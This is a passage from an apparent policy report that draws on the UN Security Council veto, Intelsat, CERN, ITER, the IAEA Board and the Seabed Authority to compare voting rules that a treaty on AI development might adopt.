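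James argues that the leaders of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China all wanted a veto, contrary to the popular account that Stalin forced it on a reluctant United States. They disagreed over whether a permanent member could use it in a dispute to which it was a party. The Soviet Union insisted that it could, because the League of Nations had expelled it for attacking Finland and it expected little support on the new Council. The United States and Britain could more easily accept a duty to abstain because they expected other members to side with them. The state most likely to be outvoted therefore cared most about the veto, regardless of its military strength.

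The Americans came to see advantages in the Soviet position. In January 1945 President Roosevelt worried aloud that the United States would have no vote in a dispute with Mexico. The powers had failed to settle whether parties to a dispute could vote at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, but at Yalta in February 1945 they agreed that parties would abstain on peaceful settlement and could vote on everything else. The American government also had to persuade the Senate. Truman, who became president that April, later wrote that no arrangement without the veto would have passed. The Senate approved the Charter 89 to 2.

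At the San Francisco conference, which opened in April 1945, smaller states objected that the veto violated the sovereign equality the great powers had promised them. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, accepted a veto over the use of force, since the great powers would do the fighting, but objected to "a veto on a talking match". Australia proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes.

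On 22 May the smaller states put 23 questions about the veto to the sponsoring governments. The answers exposed a split, because the Soviet Union claimed that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* told Australia's acting prime minister that the American secretary of state would not sign a Charter interpreted that way. An American envoy raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow on 6 June, and Stalin dropped the claim.

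The great powers conceded nothing further. Tom Connally, an American senator, told the delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a copy of the draft. Australia's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, read the result as general approval of his view, since several of the abstaining countries, including Canada and India, had said they supported it. But amendments needed a two-thirds majority, so this one would have failed even if every abstaining delegation had voted for it. The committee then approved the voting rule by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions.

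France at first intended to refuse a permanent seat and might have led the campaign against the veto. It accepted the seat shortly before the conference, partly to protect its colonies from interference, and the campaign lost its most powerful potential leader. James concludes that the UN could not have existed without vetoes for the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but could have existed without vetoes for France and China. Britain wanted France as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe, and the United States wanted China as a counterweight in Asia. V2, the conjecture that control follows contribution, explains the American, Soviet and British vetoes better than the French and Chinese ones.

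### What the smaller states received

Apart from the right to discuss any dispute, most of the smaller states' gains lay outside the Council. The United Nations yearbook for 1946–47 describes how they strengthened the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly can discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations, except on a dispute that the Council is already handling. The smaller states also kept permanent seats out of the Economic and Social Council, which deals with development and human rights. Within the Security Council, a state that is asked for troops can take part and vote in decisions on how to use them.

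The other states also had some protection inside the Council. Decisions then needed seven of the eleven votes, so the five permanent members could not pass anything without two of the six elected members. According to Forethought, the permanent members insisted on the veto and the other states insisted on the supermajority. Today the permanent members need the votes of four elected members, and any seven elected members can block a proposal together.

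The Charter has no exit clause, but the conference recorded that a member need not stay if an amendment changed its rights without its agreement, or if the UN proved unable to keep the peace. Several delegations had said they would accept the veto more readily if a later conference could revise it without the great powers' unanimous consent, but the Charter does not allow this.

### How much power the veto gives

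A proposal passes if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote for it. The elected members can vote yes or no in 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. In 176 of these (1 + 10 + 45 + 120), fewer than four vote yes, which leaves 848 winning coalitions.

Each permanent member is decisive in all 848 winning coalitions. An elected member is decisive only when exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways. The total number of decisive votes is 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080. A permanent member's Banzhaf share is therefore 848 ÷ 5,080, or 16.7 per cent, and an elected member's is 84 ÷ 5,080, or 1.65 per cent. The NLI Research Institute (2022) also counts 848 winning coalitions and finds a ratio of about ten to one between permanent and elected members.

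The Shapley–Shubik index measures a member's voting power as the chance that it completes a winning coalition when the fifteen members join in random order. An elected member can do this only if it joins ninth and all five permanent members are among the first eight. Together, the ten elected members have a 56 in 3,003 chance of doing so, or 1.9 per cent, divided equally among them.

| | Each permanent member | Each elected member |
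|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf share | 16.7% | 1.65% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 19.6% | 0.19% |
| Power to prevent action | 100% | 9.9% |
| Power to initiate action | 2.7% | 0.26% |

A permanent member has about 10 times the voting power of an elected member on the Banzhaf index and 105 times on the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf index gives every winning coalition the same weight. Of these coalitions, 210 include exactly four elected members, each of whom is decisive, and only one includes all fifteen members, in which no elected member is decisive.

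The Shapley–Shubik index gives the unanimous coalition far more weight. Each permanent member comes last in one fifteenth of all orders, and its veto makes it decisive each time. These orders account for a third of its score. When members join in support one at a time, the proposal usually has its nine votes before the last permanent member agrees, so the index counts that member as decisive.

The lower half of the table uses Coleman's measures. A permanent member can prevent any action but has little power to initiate one, because it needs the votes of the other four and at least four elected members. It therefore has reason to seek the support of elected members, who tend to receive more foreign aid while they serve. All of these figures are calculated as if an abstention were a vote against, so they overstate how prone the Council is to deadlock under its actual rules.

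According to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power Voting Systems Like the United Nations Security Council*, the Council's voting rule is equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, and requiring 39 of the 45 votes to pass a proposal. The founders of an AI body could therefore give every state one vote and still create a steeply weighted system by giving some states a veto.

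### Why the vetoes have survived every reform plan

Article 108 of the Charter requires two thirds of the UN's members to vote for an amendment in the General Assembly and two thirds to then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A permanent member can abstain from a Council vote without blocking the decision, but it can block an amendment by never ratifying it.

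The members have enlarged the Council once. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, the Assembly adopted the change in December 1963, and it took effect in August 1965, raising the number of elected seats from six to ten and the votes needed from seven to nine. The permanent members lost very little voting power. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* puts each one's Shapley–Shubik index at 19.74 per cent before the change and about 19.6 per cent after. Each elected member's index fell from 0.22 to 0.19 per cent, although more states could now serve.

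Governments have argued about a second enlargement of the Council for decades. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan support one another's claims to permanent seats, and have offered to postpone any use of a veto. The African Union wants at least two permanent seats for Africa, with vetoes for as long as any country has them. A group that includes Italy and Pakistan opposes new permanent seats and would add only elected ones. Some of its members are regional rivals of the candidates.

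*Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an analysis of Council procedure, describes examples from the negotiations of Councils with 21 to 27 members. In a Council of 27, a resolution could pass with 12 members against it, so it would need 15 votes. If the present five still had the only vetoes, the other 22 members would together have 2.5 per cent of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index, or 0.11 per cent each. A new permanent member without a veto would have no more power on this index than an elected member, though it would not have to campaign for its seat.

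If six of the new seats carried vetoes, four for the candidates and two for African states, each of the eleven veto holders would have about 9 per cent of the voting power, less than half of what each permanent member has now. The other 16 members would share about 0.003 per cent. The current veto holders have an obvious reason to refuse, and states that expect to hold only elected seats have little reason to press them.

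The Assembly has had more success in making vetoes embarrassing. In its first year it asked the permanent members to ensure that the veto did not impede prompt decisions, in a resolution reproduced in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Since 2022 it has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

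The Assembly debated that veto on 1 October, the last day allowed. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), China defended its vote, other delegates argued for extending the panel, and the Assembly's president was to send the Council a summary. The debate could not revive the panel. Four weeks later, Russia vetoed the American draft on Western Sahara, the second resolution stopped by a veto in just over six weeks. Negotiations on reforming the Council were still under way in October 2026 and had produced no amendment.

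### Do the vetoes keep the peace among great powers?

Comparing the UN with the League of Nations suggests that a veto is not enough to bring in a powerful state if the treaty also imposes heavy automatic obligations. Supporters of the veto say that it keeps the great powers inside the UN, where all five are still members after eighty years. The League also gave the great powers vetoes, but the United States never joined, and Japan and Germany left. The US Senate rejected the League's treaty mainly because it contained a standing promise to defend other members' territory, which a veto could not cancel.

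Supporters also say the veto stops the Council from taking decisions it couldn't enforce. The argument is convincing for military action, since an attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a world war, but much less so for the Iran panel, which needed no soldiers and had the support of eleven members.

Critics point to the Council's paralysis when a permanent member is involved in a conflict, as when Russia vetoed action over its own invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Requiring parties to a conflict to abstain on every decision about it would help in such cases, but permanent members also use their vetoes to protect other states. Iran has no seat on the Council, so an abstention rule would not have saved the panel.

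The veto can end existing arrangements as well as block new ones. When a mandate has an end date, any permanent member can let it lapse by vetoing the renewal. On Western Sahara, the American draft would have kept the peacekeeping mission until April 2027 and the Russian draft until October 2027. Neither passed, so the mandate ran out on 31 October 2026, earlier than either government had proposed.

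### An AI treaty that named its leaders

The Council's history suggests that a treaty naming today's AI leaders as veto holders could help persuade them to join. The United States and China would each know that the other members could not outvote them, and China would probably value that more in a body where most members were American allies, as the Soviet Union did in 1945. But if the treaty itself limited AI training, a veto over later decisions would not release either country from the limit. The United States might reject such a treaty, as it rejected the one that created the League of Nations.

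Vetoes granted to named states would also outlast the reasons for granting them. The Chinese government that received a veto in 1945 lost the mainland in 1949 but kept the veto until 1971, while it governed little more than Taiwan. The Soviet Union's seat passed to Russia. A state could lose its lead in AI much faster than states lost military power, and it could still block any amendment to remove its veto.

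Founders could instead let the vetoes expire after perhaps ten years unless the members voted to renew them. As on Western Sahara, the default would then favour those content to see the arrangement end, in this case the members without vetoes. A leading state might accept such a term if it mainly feared being outvoted in the first years, but would probably refuse if it expected to need the most protection later.

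In September 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In the nuclear system, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites and can report violations to the Security Council. If an AI treaty copied this, the five permanent members could veto its enforcement, whatever the treaty's own voting rules. Russia, France and Britain could each block sanctions despite having little of the world's compute, while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have no veto even though the supply of chips depends on them.

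Suppose inspectors found that an American company had trained a model beyond the limit. The United States could veto any sanctions. China could do the same for a Chinese company, and either could protect an ally this way. The Council could punish a country such as Malaysia if no permanent member objected. In practice, enforcement through the Council would apply mainly to states that have no permanent seat and no permanent member willing to protect them.

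An inspector's finding can be useful even if, as supporters of the veto could reply, nobody can coerce the United States or China over AI. Other governments could use it to decide whether to keep selling chips to the violator or keep observing the limit themselves. Evatt's distinction between talking and shooting would suit such a treaty. The treaty's own inspectorate could investigate and publish its findings without a vote, under a mandate that never needed renewal, and only coercive measures would go to the Council.

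The leading AI powers might object, as the sponsors of the Charter did, that an investigation starts a chain of events. This objection would have some force, because a published finding could lead to lost sales or a chip embargo. In 1945, though, the Soviet Union gave up its claim to a veto over discussion once the United States refused to sign a Charter that contained one. Smaller states alone had not won that concession, which suggests that a veto-free inspectorate would need the support of at least one leading AI power.

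## Votes tied to investment: Intelsat, CERN and ITER

A permanent member's veto on the Security Council does not depend on what it pays, but states that build something expensive together have more reason to link votes to money. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, ran a worldwide satellite network. CERN operates particle accelerators near Geneva, and ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. In each case governments shared the cost of one technical system, as they would in a joint AI laboratory, but each organization divided the votes differently.

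### Intelsat's interim agreement

In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers owned half of it, the public owned the other half, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later, the United States and its allies founded Intelsat under a temporary treaty, reproduced in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each government could take part directly or through a telecommunications body, and the United States took part through Comsat.

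An Intelsat member's quota determined its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The founders expected to spend $200 million, so the American quota of 61 per cent came to $122 million and Vatican City's 0.05 per cent to $100,000. They based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic, but also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. This raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

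| Founding members | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France and West Germany | 6.1 each |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 together |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 together |

The governing committee had to try for unanimity. If that failed, a simple majority of votes could settle ordinary matters, and the United States held a majority by itself. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellite, the main budget items and large contracts, required 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. For these, the United States needed 12.5 votes from its partners. The partners had only 39 votes in total, so they could not pass anything without the United States.

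For four of the fourteen (the type of satellite, budget items, contracts and launches), the extra requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes after 60 days if the decision concerned the initial global system. Opponents needed more than 26.5 votes to block a decision under the first requirement and more than 30.5 under the second. The European members had 30.5 votes, so if united they could delay the first satellites for two months but could not stop them alone. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly the 8.5 votes that the United States would need. The American negotiators had insisted on including those three countries as a counterweight to Europe.

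New members reduced everyone's quota in proportion, but the treaty limited the newcomers' original quotas to 17 per cent in total. The treaty's annex lists the starting American quota as 61.0 per cent, so it could never fall below 61 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent, and the United States kept its majority on ordinary matters. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history that recommends a similar body for advanced AI, gives the starting quota as 60.1 per cent, which would have allowed it to fall to 49.9 per cent.

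Newcomers also weakened Europe's position, because the number of votes the United States needed from other members was fixed at 12.5. Once non-European newcomers held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan would have shrunk to about 8.1 per cent, and the two groups together could supply the 12.5. If all of these members supported the United States, it could take any important decision without European votes. This was a realistic prospect, because the American negotiators expected developing countries to accept their terms readily.

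Comsat also managed the system. It drew up the budgets, recommended satellite designs, assessed bids and operated the satellites. The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, but Comsat, its largest member, would usually have written the proposal.

In return for their money, the other members received votes and the right to use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties. When bids were equally good, contracts were also to be spread among members' countries roughly in line with quotas.

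### Why the United States accepted less control

The United States could have built the network by itself. It had a large technical lead, and Comsat had raised $200 million from investors and already ordered the first satellite. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but concluded that they lacked the technology. Europe had no rocket that could carry large communications satellites to high orbit until the first Ariane in 1979, and from 1965 the US government did not allow communications satellites outside Intelsat to be launched from American soil.

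According to Forethought, the American government chose an international system before it had consulted any foreign government. It was losing the space race and wanted a quick success in a field where it led the Soviet Union. It also hoped to win influence in developing countries, which would have been harder with a network it had imposed. It needed some foreign cooperation in any case, because other states had to build ground stations or let American companies build them, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave every state one vote.

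The likely alternative in the United States was a network owned by AT&T, which dominated American telephone service. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, and it favoured satellites in lower orbits, which needed more expensive ground stations. The US government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and would be easier for poor countries to use.

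In the terms of the earlier three-state example, the United States had a strong outside option, but that option could not provide what it most wanted, a network with willing members. More control would have helped the United States little if it had kept other countries out or made the network look like an American possession.

The bargain was easier to reach because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The United States therefore sought the most control in the first years, when members would choose the type of satellite. In return, it promised to negotiate permanent terms later, which it expected to be less favourable to itself. A state that expected its lead to grow would have less reason to make that bargain.

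The arrangement worked reasonably well. Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, eight months after the treaty opened for signature. By the end of that year, according to NASA, Early Bird had provided 150 telephone half-circuits and 80 hours of television. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing but about two years after the treaty's target. The committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This may mean that the weights mattered little, or that members did not bother to contest votes they would have lost.

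### The permanent agreements

Negotiations on permanent terms began in 1969, and a proposal by Japan and Australia became the basis for a compromise. The resulting *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) took effect in February 1973. *INTELSAT* (Levy, 1975) describes the regime as the outcome of both technology and politics.

The United States could have prevented the change, because the new agreement needed the approval of two thirds of the members, holding two thirds of the quotas, and the temporary agreement stayed in force until then. But the main technical choices had been made, and the United States had promised that every member would have a chance to help set general policy. Blocking the new agreement would probably have lost it much of the goodwill it had founded Intelsat to win.

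Under the new terms, shares followed actual use. Every March, Intelsat set each member's investment share at the percentage of Intelsat's charges that the member had incurred over the previous six months. No member could have less than 0.05 per cent. Members whose shares rose paid those whose shares fell. If the system was worth $500 million, for example, a member that went from 40 to 38 per cent would receive $10 million and pay less towards new satellites.

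This avoided the outdated voting weights that have troubled the IMF. Nobody had to vote for an adjustment, and a state that lost votes got some of its money back. Each state's use was also hard to dispute, since Intelsat sold the service and knew what it had charged. A joint AI laboratory that sold access to its models could calculate shares the same way, which would be much easier than estimating how much compute each country uses.

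Intelsat's Board of Governors ran the system. Each governor represented a large investor or a group of smaller ones. A governor's votes equalled the part of the investment share that came from international traffic and certain domestic traffic, such as calls across the high seas. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The others divided any excess equally, which helped the smallest most in proportion to their votes. If the United States were entitled to 50 per cent and there were 20 other governors, each of them would gain half a percentage point, so a governor with 1 per cent would have 1.5 and one with 8 per cent would have 8.5.

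The Board could take a major decision in either of two ways:

- at least four governors voted for it, and they held two thirds of the votes; or
- all the governors except three or fewer voted for it, however many votes they held.

With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could prevent the others from reaching two thirds. This would have given it a veto, but the alternative route let the other governors pass a decision by number alone unless at least three of them sided with the United States. The smaller investors had similar protection, since the United States and two large partners could not decide anything by themselves.

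Intelsat also gained an Assembly in which every member state had one vote. Decisions on matters of substance normally needed a two-thirds majority. The Assembly discussed general policy, confirmed the Director General and approved amendments to the treaty, but it did not run the network. It could only make recommendations on most questions of policy, so the large investors gave up little control by accepting equal votes there.

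Amendments were the important exception. Once the Assembly approved an amendment, it took effect if two thirds of the members ratified it and together held two thirds of the investment shares, or if 85 per cent of the members ratified it, whatever their shares. In an organisation of 100 states, any 85 could therefore change the treaty over the largest investor's objections. At the IMF and the UN, by contrast, the United States can block any amendment alone.

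Comsat kept its management role for a transitional period, under a contract that ran for six years from the treaty's entry into force. A Director General answerable to the Board took over supervision before the contract ended in 1979.

| | US share | Could the US pass a major decision alone? | Could it block one alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61.0% of votes | No, it needed 12.5 more votes, or 8.5 for some decisions after 60 days | Yes |
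| Lowest possible before 1973 | 50.6% of votes | No, same requirement | Yes |
| From 1973 | At most 40% of votes | No, it needed two thirds of the votes and three other governors | No, it needed three other governors |
| 1996 | 19% of investment | No, same requirement | No, it also needed many more votes |

The last figure comes from GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress. Comsat still had the largest single share, but Intelsat by then had 139 members. Comsat's share could also rise, and Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* describes an increase of about two percentage points in one year. Within about three decades, the United States had gone from a guaranteed majority to less than a fifth of the investment, under rules it had accepted in advance.

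### Intersputnik, competition and privatisation

The Soviet Union proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1968 and set it up in 1971. It remained tiny compared with Intelsat. The Soviet Union lagged in satellite technology and had less need of an international network, since most of its long-distance communications were domestic. Governments dissatisfied with American control of Intelsat therefore had no good alternative, and fear of losing members to Intersputnik was not why the United States made its concessions. Soviet competition mattered more at the beginning, when it gave the United States a reason to share the system at all.

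Intelsat's near-monopoly lasted for over a decade. Domestic satellite systems appeared in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable in 1988. A study that RAND helped to fund found that annual growth in Intelsat's full-time voice and data circuits had fallen from about 25 per cent in 1980 to 7 per cent. In 1984 the United States authorised private companies to compete with Intelsat directly.

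Tying votes to investment gave control to members that profited from limiting competition. In many countries, the organisation that owned a share of Intelsat was also the national telephone monopoly, and sometimes the authority that licensed its rivals. GAO reported that these owners generally charged large markups on Intelsat's services, on top of the return on their investment. A company that wanted to launch its own satellites also had to discuss its plans with Intelsat, and so reveal business information to a competitor. An AI laboratory that gave votes to its investors could face the same conflict of interest if those investors also decided which other AI services their citizens could use.

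Some owners wanted change too, because they thought Intelsat decided too slowly to keep up with the market. It usually worked by consensus among members with very different interests. Developing countries were the most reluctant to change Intelsat. Many doubted that private companies would offer them basic services at reasonable prices, although a US Treasury official noted that no private company had ever refused service to any country. Any amendment needed ratification by at least two thirds of the members, so 47 of the 139 could have blocked one.

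The American government and Comsat proposed to cut Intelsat to about half its size and transfer the rest to a new company, in which the existing owners would hold at most 20 per cent. U.S. Congress' *Communications Satellite Competition and Privatization Act of 1998* (1998), a House bill, went further and was meant to privatise all of Intelsat. That year Intelsat transferred five satellites to a separate company, and in 2001 its members privatised the rest.

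Forethought attributes this largely to a loss of support in rich countries. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rate for the same kind of service, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor ones as well. The United States had also lost interest in winning over developing countries after the Cold War. The case fits Lipscy's argument that competition makes institutions more willing to change. It also shows that a low vote share may do little to limit a leading state, since the United States could open the largest market to Intelsat's rivals in 1996 even though it could not outvote the other members.

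### Why large payers accept equal votes at CERN

CERN's members contribute roughly in line with national income, but each has one vote on its Council. According to Forethought, the Council makes ordinary decisions by majority and aims for consensus. Equal voting was controversial, and outside observers had pushed for weighted votes. CERN has kept equal voting since it was founded in 1954 and now has 25 members, mostly in Europe.

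Thirteen members could in theory outvote the twelve that pay the most. The danger to a large payer depends on how the benefits are distributed. Suppose a new machine costs 100 units and is worth 150, and a large country pays 20 units while a small one pays 1. If benefits are proportional to contributions, perhaps because countries with larger economies have more physicists who will use the machine, the large country gets 30 and the small one 1.5. Each receives 1.5 times what it paid, so they should agree about whether to build the machine.

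If all 25 members instead benefited equally, each would get 6 units. After payments, the small country would gain 5 and the large one would lose 14. A majority of small members could then keep voting for costly projects at the large payers' expense. Equal votes are much safer when a member's benefits rise with its payments.

CERN comes fairly close to the safe case. Its members are mostly neighbours with similar scientific aims, which fits Posner and Sykes's prediction that similar states will accept weaker safeguards. It publishes its research, so the Council has no profits to divide and a majority can't deprive a large payer of the results. Large payers also have influence beyond their votes, because if one left, the others would have to pay much more or cut the programme. The Council prefers consensus and has a strong reason to avoid that outcome.

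A laboratory for AI safety research could operate in much the same way if it published its findings and its members had similar aims. A laboratory that built the most capable models could not, because its members would have to decide who could use the models, who earned money from them and what stayed secret. Large contributors would have far more to lose from those votes than from a disagreement about a particle accelerator.

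### ITER's weighted votes and universal veto

ITER's seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU, which hosts the reactor, contributes 45.6 per cent of the cost, and the other six contribute 9.1 per cent each. Forethought reports that votes are proportional to contributions. But the members must agree unanimously on the budget, the Director-General, changes to how they divide the cost, new members and amendments. They also needed unanimity to adopt the weighted voting system.

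If an ordinary decision at ITER required a simple majority, the EU could pass it with any one partner, and the other six members could outvote the EU only by acting together. The weights apply to the less important decisions, but every member can veto those that commit it to spend more, so the EU has no more formal power over the budget than India, although it pays five times as much.

Such a rule makes sense for a project of this kind. Nobody knew what the reactor would cost, because nobody had built one like it, so a member with 9.1 per cent of the votes would have been reckless to let the others increase its bill without its consent. The EU also needed partners to pay for more than half the project, and several of them were strategic rivals that were unlikely to trust one another with a majority.

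The rule becomes a problem when the project needs more money. ITER's previous schedule had included a brief first test in 2025. In 2024, its managers postponed the start of research operations to 2034 and estimated the additional cost at about €5 billion. If the members divided that sum by their present shares, the EU would pay about €2.3 billion and each of the other six about €455 million. Any one of those six could hold up the full €5 billion by objecting to its own share. It could also demand something in return for its agreement, such as contracts for its companies, and the others would find it hard to refuse with a reactor half built.

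Unanimity did not necessarily cause ITER's delays. Defective components and the pandemic also set the project back, and a reactor that no one has built before would probably have overrun under any voting rule. Unanimity more plausibly slowed the response, because a revised budget could not pass until the most reluctant government agreed. A majority rule would have been faster, but some members might then never have joined.

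### Conditions that favour each rule

| | Intelsat from 1973 | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | By use of the system | By national income | EU 45.6%, six others 9.1% each |
| What members receive | Telephone and data service, with a return on capital | Published research | Research and technical knowledge |
| Ordinary votes | By use, up to 40% | One each | By contribution |
| Major decisions | Two thirds of votes, or nearly all governors | Majority, but members seek consensus | Unanimity on the budget and other key matters |

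Commercial returns help explain Intelsat's weighted votes, since its Board set prices and approved investments that affected what each owner earned. They can't be the whole explanation, because ITER also weights votes and earns nothing. Intelsat and ITER also have in common one contributor far larger than any other. CERN has several large contributors, none of which provides close to half the budget, so it never had to accommodate a single indispensable one.

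The largest contributor does not always get the most control. The United States began with 61 per cent of the votes at Intelsat and a guaranteed majority on ordinary matters, while the EU has nearly half the votes at ITER but no advantage on the budget. Their bargaining positions differed. In 1964 the United States was the only Intelsat partner that could have gone ahead alone, whereas at ITER the EU needed partners that were powerful enough to insist on a veto.

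Members seem to accept equal votes more readily when they are similar, as at CERN. But similarity was not enough at Intelsat, where the founders weighted the votes even though nearly all of them were American allies. Three organisations are too few to separate these influences properly.

An AI laboratory founded today would fall between early Intelsat and ITER. The United States hosts a larger share of the world's AI compute than it held of Intelsat's votes in 1964, which suggests that it would ask for similar control. But it relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its chips, whereas it needed no foreign technology to build satellites. Those suppliers could ask for more influence than the 12.5 votes that America's partners obtained in 1964. If China also joined, a unanimity rule for the most sensitive decisions would be more likely, as would the delays that such a rule can cause.

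All three organisations decided what to do with equipment that their members had paid for together, whereas a limit on AI training would restrict what members did with their own equipment. Intelsat came closest to this by requiring members to consult its Assembly before setting up separate satellite systems for international public services. The Assembly could consider whether a system would do Intelsat significant economic harm, but it could only make a recommendation, and the treaty exempted systems built solely for national security. The United States accepted a declining share of the votes in an organisation that could not stop it from building its own satellites.

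## Reserved seats and double majorities

Intelsat's members limited American control by capping the votes the United States could cast. An institution's founders can also reserve seats for leading states, let separate groups of members block decisions, or require a proposal to win two separate majorities. These methods all give leading states some protection, but none lets one state pass a decision alone.

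### Seats for the most advanced nuclear states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. A 35-member Board of Governors supervises its work. Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board designates each year the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. It also designates the most advanced member from each of eight regions not represented among the ten. These designated members hold 13 seats. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms, mostly by region.

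Every governor has one vote, whether their state is designated or elected. A simple majority decides most questions, while the budget and the choice of Director General need two thirds. Designated states can stay on the Board indefinitely, but most elected members can't serve two terms in a row. In *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the Board's membership, Mayhew (2026) recounts Pakistan's complaint in 1977 that states in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited over nine years on average between turns.

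If all 35 governors vote, any 12 can block a two-thirds decision, so the 13 designated members could block one together. They include rivals, however, and countries have formed blocking groups with their allies instead. In 1981 the Soviet Union and its allies kept both leading candidates for Director General below two thirds through repeated ballots. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the Board settled on Hans Blix of Sweden on the last day the General Conference could approve him.

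A supermajority rule protects a minority only if the members agree that it applies. The IAEA Statute lets a simple majority of the Board decide which additional questions need two thirds. In 1987 the Board decided that a simple majority was enough to recommend suspending South Africa. It then recommended suspension by 22 votes to 12, over Western objections. Under a two-thirds rule, the recommendation would have failed by one vote.

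A designated seat also does not protect a state in the General Conference. In 1982 Arab states wanted the Conference to suspend Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor. They could not get the required two-thirds majority, so they proposed an amendment rejecting the Israeli delegation's credentials, which needed only a simple majority. It passed by one vote. The United States, the largest contributor, withdrew from the IAEA's work and did not return until February 1983.

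### Who counts as advanced

The Statute does not say how to measure which states are most advanced, and members have failed to agree on a method. In 1982 Spain proposed basing designated seats on nuclear generating capacity, which the IAEA could verify. In 1988 a working group tested six bases for dividing seats, including population, research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that no single factor was sufficient. In the 1990s a group of experts largely agreed on a list of criteria but not on how to weight them.

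The outgoing Board therefore still makes the decision, and its designated members help choose their own successors. In 1969 the United States already described the Board as having "11 de facto permanent members". More recently, Iran has complained that the advanced states' membership perpetuates itself.

The criterion has still allowed some change. Brazil held the designated seat for Latin America in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973. When China joined in 1984, the Board agreed without discussion to recommend raising the number of most advanced members from nine to ten. The amendment did not take legal effect until December 1989, but China has held a designated seat since 1984.

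The Board could have designated China without an amendment by dropping one of the nine. Adding a seat allowed all nine to stay. If the treaty had listed the nine by name, members would have had to amend it to add China, and any state with a veto over amendments could have blocked the change.

Changing the size of the Board is much harder. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would give the Board 18 designated and 25 elected seats, but two thirds of the members must accept it before it takes effect. By 2025, 68 of the 120 members needed had accepted it. The threshold had been 96 in 2007 and rose as membership grew. At the pace since 2017, about one acceptance a year, reaching 120 would take another half-century even if membership stopped growing.

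The Board has also used its discretion for political ends. South Africa long held the African seat as the continent's most advanced nuclear state. The IAEA's General Conference objected in a 1976 resolution, *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors*, that the apartheid government could not represent Africa and had no nuclear cooperation with the rest of the continent. The next year the Board designated Egypt instead. South Africa regained the seat after apartheid. Its foreign ministry, DIRCO, attributes this to the country's advanced nuclear infrastructure in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*.

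Leading states can more easily lose their seats at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Its treaty requires adequate representation on its Council for states of chief importance in air transport, but all the members elect the Council every three years. Russia lost its seat in this category in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, although it was still a major aviation state. The United States or China might want an AI treaty to guarantee a seat to any state above a measured level of capability, so that other members could not vote it off. The founders would then have to agree on a measure, which the IAEA's members have never done.

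### Chambers at the Seabed Authority

The United States and other industrial countries objected to the 1982 terms for the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining. Governments therefore negotiated new terms, set out in the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). The Authority's 36-member Council now has four chambers, which are groups of members with a shared interest.

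| Chamber | Seats | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | States with more than 2 per cent of world consumption or imports of the minerals |
| Investors | 4 | States among the eight that have invested most in seabed mining |
| Exporters | 4 | Major exporters that mine the same minerals on land |
| Developing states | Up to 24 | Six that represent special interests, plus those elected by region |

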